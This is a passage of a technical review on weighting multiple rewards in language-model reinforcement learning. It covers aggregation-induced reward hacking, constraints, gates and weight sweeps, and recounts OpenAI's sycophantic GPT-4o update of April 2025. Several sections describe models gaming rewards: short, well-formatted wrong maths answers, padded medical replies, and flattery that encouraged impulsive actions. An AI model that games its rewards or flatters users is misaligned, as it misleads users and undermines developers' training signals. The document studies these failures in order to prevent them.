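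Newer work on image generation also suggests that adding a reward can postpone over-optimization. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a model on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects. The model learned to produce the objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding a reward based on human preferences made the images richer and delayed this problem, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training.

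*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) proposes that the policy mainly exploits the reward models that predict human preferences least accurately. If so, a designer should worry more about the weight on the least accurate reward than about the other weights. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that a policy can be Pareto-optimal on all the rewards it has and still be worse by the true reward, so balancing the rewards well isn't enough.

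### When easy rewards crowd out accuracy

Valid criteria can also lead to reward hacking when they are combined. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems with GRPO. The three rewards were for a correct answer, the right format and a length under about 3,000 tokens. With equal weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns two of the three points. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy on the training problems fell from 26% to 9%. Correct answers then became so rare that many groups of sampled answers provided little training signal about accuracy.

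The proposed remedy, AMRP, changes the weights during training. For each reward, it multiplies three signals: how far the reward's average lies below the others, how much its scores vary, and whether it has stopped improving. Rewards with a high product get more weight. The table shows the results, averaged over three maths benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
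| Fixed weights, 1:1:1 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, 2:1:1 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Doubling the relative weight on accuracy raised accuracy by eight points, so the weights clearly mattered here. The 2:1:1 model also did better on format and length than the 1:1:1 model. If that isn't due to chance, training with equal weights got stuck well below what it could have reached on its own reward, as Yuan and colleagues argue.

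The comparison with AMRP is less clear. If all three criteria count equally, both models with fixed weights are better than the AMRP model. AMRP beats the 2:1:1 model only for a designer who values accuracy at least 3.7 times as much as each of the other criteria. Most people who want a maths model probably value accuracy that much, but neither set of fixed weights reflected that preference, and Yuan and colleagues report no run with fixed weights that unequal.

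The training algorithm mattered more than this change of weights. With equal weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group. A second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% under GRPO with equal weights, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

The evidence for AMRP is stronger on questions that require citations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 65.7 on correctness and 85.4 on citations, compared with 37.4 and 81.0 for equal weights. Because AMRP scored higher on both criteria, it would come out ahead however the two were weighted. When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which correlate strongly, AMRP scored 81.6 overall and equal weights scored 81.0. The main results come from single runs, so a difference that small could be noise.

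### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

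A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, and that these signals and their relative weights shape how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably added to the problem, because it can favour agreeable answers.

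This seems to be a problem with the weights. Adding a term to a sum reduces every other term's share, even if their weights stay the same. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer, and the new signal adds $s$ points multiplied by a weight $w$. Flattery then raises the total reward only if $ws > 1$. If $s$ has an upper limit, a small enough weight would have prevented this.

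The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* blames the thumbs ratings themselves, arguing that training on them will produce sycophancy. This is partly right, because a lower weight reduces the push towards flattery without removing it. But the ratings also contain useful information. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The ratings push most answers in the right direction, but they push some in the wrong one.

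OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the new signal's weight contributed to the flattery. It gives no weights and no results from training with the new signal at a lower weight or without the other changes. Rolling back the whole update doesn't isolate the weight's effect either. The choice of signal best explains why the model flattered users more, and the weight probably affected how much more.

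Choosing a safe weight would also have required a way to measure sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process included no test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy before release, treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and steer training explicitly away from sycophancy.

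## Rare failures and criteria that should not be traded

The sixth premise is that the designer cares only about the total, not about any individual criterion. This is most clearly false for rare, serious failures. Two combined rewards can agree closely on ordinary responses and still train policies whose failure rates differ by a factor of fifty.

### How correlation hides rare events

Suppose that the quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that 1% of the responses contain a violation, such as private information about a real person. Violations are independent of quality. The combined reward is the quality minus a penalty $c$ for a violation. A violation with a probability of 1% has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, so the rewards with penalties of 1 and 5 have a correlation of

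$$\frac{1 + 1 \times 5 \times 0.0099}{\sqrt{(1 + 1^2 \times 0.0099)(1 + 5^2 \times 0.0099)}} \approx 0.94.$$

Even a reward that ignores violations has a correlation of 0.995 with the first of these and 0.90 with the second.

Penalties of 1 and 5 lead to different violation rates after training. Under the exponential formula for the best policy, a penalty of $c$ multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{-c/\beta}$. At β = 1, a penalty of 1 reduces the violation rate from 1% to about 0.37%, and a penalty of 5 reduces it to about 0.007%. In a million responses, that is about 3,700 violations with the smaller penalty and about 70 with the larger one. Average quality rises by one standard deviation with either penalty.

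The correlation between the two rewards is less informative when violations are rarer. If only one response in 10,000 initially contained a violation, the correlation would be above 0.999, but the larger penalty would still leave only about 1/55 as many violations as the smaller one.

The flat maximum still holds for the total reward. If the true penalty for a violation is 5 points, the policy trained with a penalty of 1 has an average true reward of 0.98, and the one trained with a penalty of 5 has 1.00. A designer who accepts 5 as the true penalty should hardly care which policy to use. Someone who finds 3,700 leaks of private information unacceptable either thinks the true penalty is far above 5 or doesn't want to trade leaks against other criteria at all.

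Actual training may not reach such low rates, because groups that contain a violation soon become rare in GRPO. With 16 responses per group, about 15% of groups contain one at the start, but only 0.1% do once the violation rate falls to 0.007%.

### Buying back a loss

A weighted sum is compensatory, which means that a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. Now suppose that responses with a violation score 3 points higher on quality on average, perhaps because private details make an answer more useful. At β = 1, training with a penalty of 1 then raises the violation rate from 1% to 6.9%, while a penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.14%. Training favours violations whenever their quality advantage exceeds the penalty.

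*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an example of this in medical advice. Training the small model Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of rubric items raised its score on that kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether a response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the response shouldn't bury the referral in text.

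Changing the weights of the rubric items didn't help; the second score was 25.3. The researchers tried only one reweighting, so a more extreme one might have done better. Grouping the items without rewording them, and giving credit for a group only if the response satisfies every item in it, raised the score to 34.9. Their full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, reached 36.8. This is still well below the untrained model's score, partly because the method still adds the groups' credit together, so extra material still earns credit.

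### Gates

A gate withholds other rewards until a response meets a condition, as in the GDPO experiments that gave the length reward only to correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate for questions about images. Its rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more of them. Otherwise it is the usual weighted sum. Models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models trained only on the final answer. The main comparison doesn't include models trained on the weighted sum without the gate, so the gain may come from the rubrics' criteria rather than the gate.

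Other gates target known exploits. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response breaks any rule against reward hacking. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a milder veto, which cancels a positive preference reward when it detects an exploit and leaves a negative one unchanged. The veto adds no bonus for avoiding the exploit, because training could exploit that bonus too.

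OpenAI used a softer version in the safety training of GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward as a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Multiplying the scores also removes the need to set weights, since multiplying either score by a constant only rescales the whole reward. But only a safety score of zero reduces the reward to zero regardless of helpfulness. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.5 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4, so the designer still has to decide how harshly to score borderline violations.

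The main objection to gates is that they can leave too little signal to learn from. If a response must meet five independent conditions and the policy meets each one half the time, only 3% of responses earn any reward, and in 78% of groups of eight, every response gets zero. When the researchers in the medical experiment put all the items into a single all-or-nothing group, every response in about two thirds of the sampled groups received the same reward. The damage was modest, since the model still scored 36.9 on the physicians' criteria, as good as with several groups, though its rubric score was 33.5 instead of 35.0.

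### Strict priority orders

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, compares responses on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties, so no gain on a lower criterion can make up for a loss on a higher one.

A strict order causes problems because measured scores hardly ever tie. Suppose one answer scores 0.999 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.998 and 0.9. A strict order picks the first, although the difference in safety is trivial and may only be noise. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) avoids this with a tolerance, keeping every option within a fixed margin of the best before moving on to the next criterion. This brings back a limited trade, since the designer accepts losing up to that much safety for more helpfulness, and someone has to choose the size of the margin.

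Language models need further approximations. *SPA* (2025) ranks harmlessness above helpfulness, but considers it infeasible to optimize harmlessness fully before starting on helpfulness, so it trains on pairs of responses chosen to reflect that order. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, start with one specialist model for each criterion. The model being trained learns from the specialist for the highest-priority criterion on which its response falls short. The method removes any part of that correction that works against a higher-priority specialist. This protected the top-priority abilities better than the existing methods they tested.

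The most direct comparison with fixed weights comes from robotics. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, adjust the paths that an already trained policy plans, without retraining it. The first priority is a feasible path and the second is the user's preference. If $g$ is the cost of infeasibility and $f$ the cost of ignoring the preference, each adjustment moves the path against the direction

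$$\nabla f + \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(\frac{\phi - \nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2},\; 0\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the rate at which $g$ has to fall. The weight $\lambda$ is therefore zero when following the preference already makes the path feasible fast enough, and otherwise only as large as necessary.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to move a rod between six obstacles, through gaps the user requested. Jia and How compared their method with a weighted sum whose weight on feasibility ranged from 0.001 to 1,000. The weighted sum succeeded in every trial only at a weight of 1. At 0.01 and below, it succeeded in at most 45% of trials. At 10 and above, it succeeded in 90%, but the arm often took detours and missed the requested gaps. Their method succeeded in every trial at settings from 0.1 to 1,000.

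The best weight also depended on the steering strength. With steps four times as large, the success rate at a weight of 1 fell to 56%, while a weight of 0.1 gave 73%. Their method reached 75% with its setting unchanged.

Jia and How reliably found that their method needs less tuning and gives more repeatable results. They don't claim a significant advantage in average success, because both methods reached the same best performance. They also point out that the two settings are different quantities, so varying both over the same range isn't by itself a fair comparison. On a second set of robot-arm tasks, a tuned weighted sum did as well as their method.

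The order mattered more for a delivery robot that had to avoid impassable kerbs first and lawns second. With their method, the robot drove an average of 2.6 metres on lawns, compared with 6.3 to 6.8 metres with the tuned weighted sums, though its routes were about 9 metres longer. Long routes can cross much more lawn than short ones, so a weight that keeps the right order on one route may fail on another. Language-model rewards could have the same problem if the range of a criterion varies between prompts, but an experiment without training can't show whether they do.

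### Choosing a limit instead of a weight

A constraint sets a target level for one criterion and lets training maximize the others as long as the policy meets it. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) suggests constraints for matters such as privacy, legality and severe safety risks, and ordinary weights for fluency and style. The usual method works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a cost $c$, such as 1 for a response with a violation and 0 for any other, and a limit $d$ on its average.
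2. The algorithm gives each response a reward of $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ combines the other criteria. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier.
3. After each batch, the algorithm compares the average cost $\bar c$ with the limit and updates the weight, with a step size of $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar c - d)\big).$$

4. The penalty keeps growing while violations exceed the limit and shrinks when they are below it. If training settles, either the average cost equals the limit or the policy meets the limit without any penalty.

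The designer thus chooses a limit instead of a weight. In the example with a 1% violation rate, a limit of 0.1% leads to a penalty of about 2.3 at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 0.1. If violations also improved quality by 3 points, the penalty at β = 1 would be 5.3. The designer could use the same limit in all three cases, but would need a different fixed weight for each.

This still involves a weighted sum. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the closest distribution satisfying such a limit has the familiar exponential form, with $\lambda$ as the penalty weight. In the ideal case, the right fixed weight would give the same policy, and the multiplier method is a way to find that weight.

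Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the method to language models. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The later rounds also added new prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the drop was not due to the multiplier alone.

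They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested more directly whether a fixed weight can match a limit. Han trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits on how often it helped with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. When trained without limits, the model gave harmful answers to 12.2% of test prompts. Limits of 20%, 10% and 5% on harmful answers led to rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Under the 20% limit, the penalty rose at first but returned to zero once the model met the limit, and the final harm rate was about the same as without limits. The run with the 5% limit ended before the model met it.

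With the 10% limit, the multiplier rose to 2.0 and then settled at about 1.4. A fixed weight of 2 gave a harm rate of 8.1%, close to that of the constrained run, but a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%. This gap suggests that the weight matters a great deal, but chance could explain much of it. Both figures come from single runs, and two repeats of the constrained run with different random seeds gave 5.1% and 9.8%.

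A limit also requires more accurate scores, because the scorer's average has to match the actual rate. To rank responses, a scorer only has to put them in the right order. One of Han's scorers put the refusal rate on harmless prompts at 18% when the true rate was 2%. Under a 10% limit, the penalty for refusing kept rising although the model was well within the limit, and this worked against the penalty for harm. Correcting the scores with labelled examples lowered the average harm rate over three runs from 7.6% to 4.8%. When Han lowered another scorer's probabilities without changing their order, the harm limit seemed to be met from the start, so the penalty dropped to zero and the limit had no effect.

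*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) compares constraints, a gate and fixed weights on a driving test. The test score for a scene is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. Otherwise it depends on progress, comfort and similar criteria. The table gives results on real scenes, where 1 is the best possible value. For fixed weights and constraints, it shows the versions that standardize each reward separately.

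| Training | Test score | Stays in drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Gate | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Equal weights | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Tuned weights | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Constraints | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Training on the gated reward made the test score worse, even though the two were the same measure. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of signal whenever the car breaks a rule. The constraints had a target of 99% compliance, which the model didn't reach for staying in the drivable area, and the car made somewhat less progress with them.

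Limits also need judgement, because someone has to decide how many violations are acceptable. A limit on an average still allows trades between responses. A policy can meet a 1% limit overall even if 20% of its responses to 5% of the prompts are violations. In *Safe RLHF*, harmless responses have negative costs, so several very safe answers can offset a harmful one. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every response, but replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning couldn't easily guarantee the stricter version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that even the average constraint isn't formally guaranteed to hold, and proposes a method that guarantees it with a chosen probability.

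Developers who use a priority order must similarly decide which criteria come first, and *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) urges them to check that their order reflects the safety they need. A limit on a violation rate is at least easy to check after training. If a random sample of 3,000 responses contains no violations, a developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

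## Training runs in which the weights were varied

The most direct way to find out whether weights matter is to train the same model several times, changing only the weights, and compare the results. Two such experiments, described earlier, gave conflicting results. Cutting the weight on length to a quarter barely changed how well a reasoning model kept to its length limit, while doubling the weight on accuracy raised another model's maths scores by eight points.

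### Sweeps that came out flat

Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to solve problems step by step. Their reward has three weights, one for a correct final answer, one for the format of the steps, and one shared by the format of the answer and the correctness of the key steps. In each of the six settings they tried, no weight was more than twice another. The best and worst settings differed by at most 0.6 points on each of five benchmarks.

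The average over the five benchmarks ranged from 60.9 to 61.2 across the different weights. Reinforcement learning raised that average by about 3.1 points, so the choice of weights changed it by about a tenth of that gain.

The theory predicts a flat result for such a narrow range of weights. Going from weights of 1:2:1 to 2:1:2 quadruples the weight on the answer relative to the format of the steps. If the four rewards were uncorrelated and varied equally, the two totals would still correlate at 0.84. In the normal case, a designer who used one setting when the other was right would lose 16% of the gain, which is half a point here. The scores under these two settings differ by at most 0.3 points. The format rewards may also have varied very little, because the model had already trained on 187,000 worked examples with marked steps.

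Removing a reward lowered scores more than changing its weight did. Without the reward for correct steps, the average over five benchmarks fell by about 1.2 points. However, the scores for that run are identical to those for ordinary GRPO without the method for finding key steps, so the run may have lacked more than the reward.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested a much wider range of weights, from 0.01 to 1.00. The weight controls how strongly their rule for picking training problems avoids those on which every response keeps getting the same score. It isn't part of the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the sweep is indirect evidence about rewards. It is still useful because the researchers also repeated their main experiment five times at a weight of 0.25, which shows how much the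 results vary by chance.

| Benchmark | Range of scores over nine weights | Standard deviation over five runs at one weight |
|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 78.3–79.9 | 1.7 |
| AIME24 | 16.7–18.5 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 61.1–62.2 | 2.1 |
| Gaokao | 65.9–67.3 | 2.1 |

Each weight had a single run with a maths model of 1.5 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst weights is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. On AIME24, the model answers 27 test problems four times each, and the gap is two answers out of 108.

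The scores in the sweep peak around 0.25, the weight the researchers adopted, but the peak may be luck. The sweep's run at 0.25 beat the average of the five runs at that weight on every benchmark. The run at 0.30 also beat that average on three of the four benchmarks.

The noise also limits how flat we can say the curve is. With these standard deviations, the difference between two single runs typically varies by 2.4 to 3.4 points from chance alone, so the sweep could easily have missed a real effect of two points.

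### A small change in accuracy and a large one in failures

An average score can also stay flat while something else changes. In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to answer questions about where objects are in images. With ordinary GRPO and rewards for the answer and its format, accuracy rose but the reasoning got worse. The model more often gave the same answer when they replaced the image with a blank one, and more often became less certain near the end of its reasoning. ProSR adds a penalty for each problem.

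The penalty for late uncertainty uses entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the model spreads its probability more widely over possible tokens. The researchers divide each chain of reasoning into the first 30%, the middle 40% and the last 30%, and average the entropy within each part. They count a failure when the last average exceeds the middle one by more than 0.2. The late-rise rate is the share of responses with this failure on a set of 480 questions.

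The table shows the results of changing the weight on this penalty while keeping the other weights fixed. Accuracy is an average over five spatial reasoning benchmarks.

| Weight on late-uncertainty penalty | Accuracy | Late-rise rate | Equivalent number out of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1 | 0.1084 | 52 |
| 0.05 | 68.8 | 0.0186 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 69.3 | 0.0017 | under 1 |
| 0.20 | 69.1 | 0.0049 | 2 |

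Doubling the weight from 0.05 to 0.10 raised accuracy by only half a point but cut the late-rise rate by a factor of eleven, so the two weights would seem equivalent to a developer who looked only at accuracy.

Accuracy is a weak measure here because the failure was already rare at a weight of 0.05. Under ordinary GRPO, about 67% of responses with a late rise were correct, compared with about 87% of other responses. Even if preventing the rise closed this whole gap, cutting its rate from 1.86% to 0.17% would raise accuracy by only about 0.3 points, too little to detect in a single run.

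The drop from nine cases to about one is probably not just luck in the choice of questions, but each weight again had only one run. Doubling the weight again, to 0.20, slightly increased the failures it was meant to prevent, so differences of one or two cases are probably noise. Most of the improvement came from including the penalty at all, since raising its weight from zero to 0.05 removed 43 of the 52 failures and provided 1.7 of the 2.2 points gained in accuracy.

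The measure also counts what the penalty is applied to, so a lower rate shows that training reduced late uncertainty, but not necessarily that the reasoning became sounder. Li and colleagues describe their measures as practical proxies.

### Ranking responses with equal and unequal weights

Results vary more with the weights in papers that propose new ways to set them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about the capital of France as its motivating example. Under equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than a plain answer that correctly names Paris, because the minor criteria outnumber the essential one.

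Their method, ICW, sets the weights for each prompt in four steps:

1. A language model compares every pair of rubric items and decides which is more important for the prompt. It sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times.
2. The method records each preference as a fixed ratio, such as 3:1, and everything else as 1:1.
3. If the preferences contradict each other too much, the model reviews them once.
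4. The method finds the weights whose ratios best fit the table of comparisons, using the table's principal eigenvector.

For three items in a clear order of importance and a ratio of 3:1, the weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. If the items were uncorrelated and varied equally, the weighted total would correlate at 0.87 with a plain count.

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks of response pairs with a known preference. Every method used the same rubrics and the same judgements of which items each response satisfied. On RubricBench, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 0.771 with equal weights to 0.795. The next table gives the average gain over equal weights across all six benchmarks.

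| Source of the weights | Average gain over equal weights (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A language model assigns numbers directly | 0.2 |
| Importance labels, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 1.5 |
| Lower weights for overlapping items | 1.7 |
| ICW | 2.6 |

Asking a model for numerical weights hardly helped. The third method, RRD-WU, doesn't take importance into account and only reduces the weight of correlated items, yet it achieved almost two thirds of ICW's gain. Much of the problem with equal weights may therefore be that they count the same quality several times, as with Elliott's six identical forecasters.

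The gain may also come from ties. Each item is pass-or-fail, so two responses that satisfy the same number of items tie under equal weights, and the test gives half credit for a tie. If a tenth of the pairs tied and unequal weights put three quarters of those in the right order, accuracy would rise by 2.5 points without any change to the other pairs. To break a tie, the weights have to be unequal in the right direction, but their exact size hardly matters. The results fit this explanation, since accuracy improved once the ratio reached 2:1 and then stayed about the same at higher ratios.

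The gains slightly overstate ICW's advantage because the researchers chose the ratio and the review threshold separately for each benchmark, while equal weights have nothing to tune.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, derive weights from the ratings themselves. They had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules and found that rules with widely spread ratings agreed less with human preferences. The correlation between the entropy of a rule's ratings and its accuracy was −0.93. ENCORE therefore weights each rule in proportion to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the entropy of its ratings, so one extra unit of entropy reduces a rule's weight by 39%.

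The table shows how often the combined score put two responses in the right order on safety tests, for reward models built on two versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models.

| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

On the first model, equal weights did slightly better than random ones, as in Dawes's results. A small network trained to choose the weights scored 86.0, half a point better than equal weights. On the second model, random weights did better than equal ones, which shouldn't happen on average if every criterion has the correct sign.

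Most of that difference comes from one test, which uses harmless questions that look dangerous. Equal weights scored 42% on it, random weights 51% and ENCORE 69%. A likely reason is that some safety rules score a refusal higher than a helpful answer. Those rules favor the wrong response to harmless questions, so the result about equal weights doesn't apply here.

### From better rankings to better models

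ENCORE reports only ranking results, but Yang and colleagues also trained models. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt to compare equal weights with ICW on three small models. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each response with a reference answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer responses.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | ICW | Equal weights' gain as a share of ICW's |
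|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.71 | 19.07 | 23.54 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.08 | 33.83 | 37.66 | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.14 | 43.70 | 46.39 | 37% |

Training with ICW's weights improved the win rate two to three times as much as training with equal weights. ICW also did better in the 12 other comparisons, which cover four more measures on the same models. On Arena-Hard, the 3B model's win rate was 31.65 with ICW and 27.58 with equal weights.

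These differences look large compared with the ranking results. The training runs used GPT-4.1-mini to check the rubric items, while the main ranking tests used a different judge. With GPT-4.1-mini, ICW's average gain in ranking accuracy was only about one point, from 67.4% to 68.3%, and ICW did slightly worse than equal weights on one benchmark.

The normal case gives an idea of what to expect from a gain of one point. If the combined score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the share of pairs in the right order is

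$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Accuracies of 67.4% and 68.3% correspond to correlations of about 0.52 and 0.54. At the same KL distance, equal weights should therefore achieve about 95% of ICW's gain, but in the experiment they achieved 35% to 49%.

Training may have amplified the small difference in ranking, since each update changes the responses that the next one compares. Alternatively, ICW's advantage may be larger on the policy's own responses than on the ranking benchmarks, which contain responses from other models. Ties could also matter more in training. If all eight responses to a prompt satisfy the same number of items, equal weights provide no signal, while unequal weights can still separate the responses. The ICW models may therefore have moved further from their starting point in the same number of steps.

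A bigger concern is that GPT-4.1 decided which items were important and later judged the trained models. A model that learns to satisfy GPT-4.1's priorities should do well with the same judge, even if people would have chosen other priorities.

The gain appears on all three models, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because each figure comes from one training run, and a win rate near 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

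Ranking accuracy also did not always predict which weights would train the best model. RRD-WU ranked responses slightly better on average than RACE-SC, which averages several sets of weights assigned by a language model. But the 3B model had a higher length-controlled win rate after training with RACE-SC (22.74) than with RRD-WU (20.42).

### Equal weights and a language model's weights at three sizes

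In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained larger models and compared two sets of fixed weights. The weights in one set were equal, and GPT-4o predicted those in the other from the rubric. Both sets served as baselines for a third method, so the researchers had little reason to favour either. The table gives the average over six benchmarks, which cover areas including writing, emotional understanding, science and health.

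| Model | Before training | Equal weights | GPT-4o's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.82 | 43.49 | 43.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.98 | 58.01 | 58.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.42 | 65.47 | 66.36 |

Training with equal weights improved the average by 8 to 11 points, and switching to GPT-4o's weights changed it by less than one point, as the prediction literature would lead us to expect. The difference may still be real on the two larger models, where GPT-4o's weights did better on all six benchmarks. With them, the 30B model scored two points higher on AlpacaEval than with equal weights. But these are only two pairs of runs, and a lucky run can raise scores on several benchmarks at once.

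The form of the reward may have made the weights matter less. The judge scores both responses in each pair on every criterion, and the response with the higher weighted total wins. The reward depends only on which response wins and whether the margin is above a threshold, so changing the weights has no effect on the reward unless it changes a winner or moves a margin across the threshold.

Changing the weights within a weighted sum made little difference, but replacing the sum with something stricter did harm. One alternative gave most of the weight to the criterion with the lowest score, and another used hard rules as a veto. Both lowered the average by about 3 to 4 points on every model compared with equal weights.

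### Weights that change during training

Focal Reward starts from fixed weights and reduces the weight on criteria that the policy already satisfies. It estimates how well the better responses in a group satisfy each criterion, as a number $P_k$ between 0 and 1. Apart from a small constant and a rescaling that keeps the total weight the same, the new weight is

$$w_k (1 - P_k)^2.$$

If two criteria start with equal weights and the policy satisfies one to 90% and the other to 40%, the factors are 0.01 and 0.36. The harder criterion then has 36 times the weight of the easier one, a far larger change than most designers would consider when tuning weights by hand.

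When Huang and colleagues applied this method to equal weights, the average score rose by 2.0 to 2.4 points. Changing the weights this much, separately for every group of responses, therefore added about a fifth to a quarter of the gain already achieved by training with equal weights. They report that the method beats the best fixed baseline in all 18 comparisons, but each comparison uses the better of two versions of the method. The version that starts from equal weights scored slightly lower than fixed equal weights on Arena-Hard with the 8B model.

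When the criteria were grouped by how well the untrained model satisfied them, Focal Reward improved scores most clearly on those that were hard at the start, where equal or preset weights had left room for improvement. This result is more informative than the benchmark averages because it shows that the method had its intended effect.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* applies a similar idea to rewards for correctness, length and format. It normalizes each reward separately, as GDPO does, and multiplies that reward's weight by $(1 - s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the reward's batch average as a share of its possible range. Setting $\gamma$ to zero restores the fixed weights.

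This can reverse whether training encourages a response. Suppose a response has a normalized score of +1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness. With equal fixed weights, its total is +1. If the batch average is 95% of the maximum for format and 40% for correctness, and $\gamma$ is 1, the total becomes

$$0.05 \times 1.5 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = -0.225.$$

In this example, the sign changes once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.44. Training then discourages a well-formatted response that it would otherwise have encouraged.

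On maths problems, the method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME24. In a setting where the model adapts how long it reasons, accuracy rose by an average of 3.8% across five benchmarks. The rewards for the easier criteria stayed close to their earlier levels. The main results come from one training run per configuration, though a smaller set of experiments used several.

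DARA, which often gives more weight to nearly mastered rewards, also improved on GDPO. It made responses meet the length limit sooner, whereas the saturation method raised accuracy. So whether a change in weights is an improvement depends on which criterion the designer cares about most.

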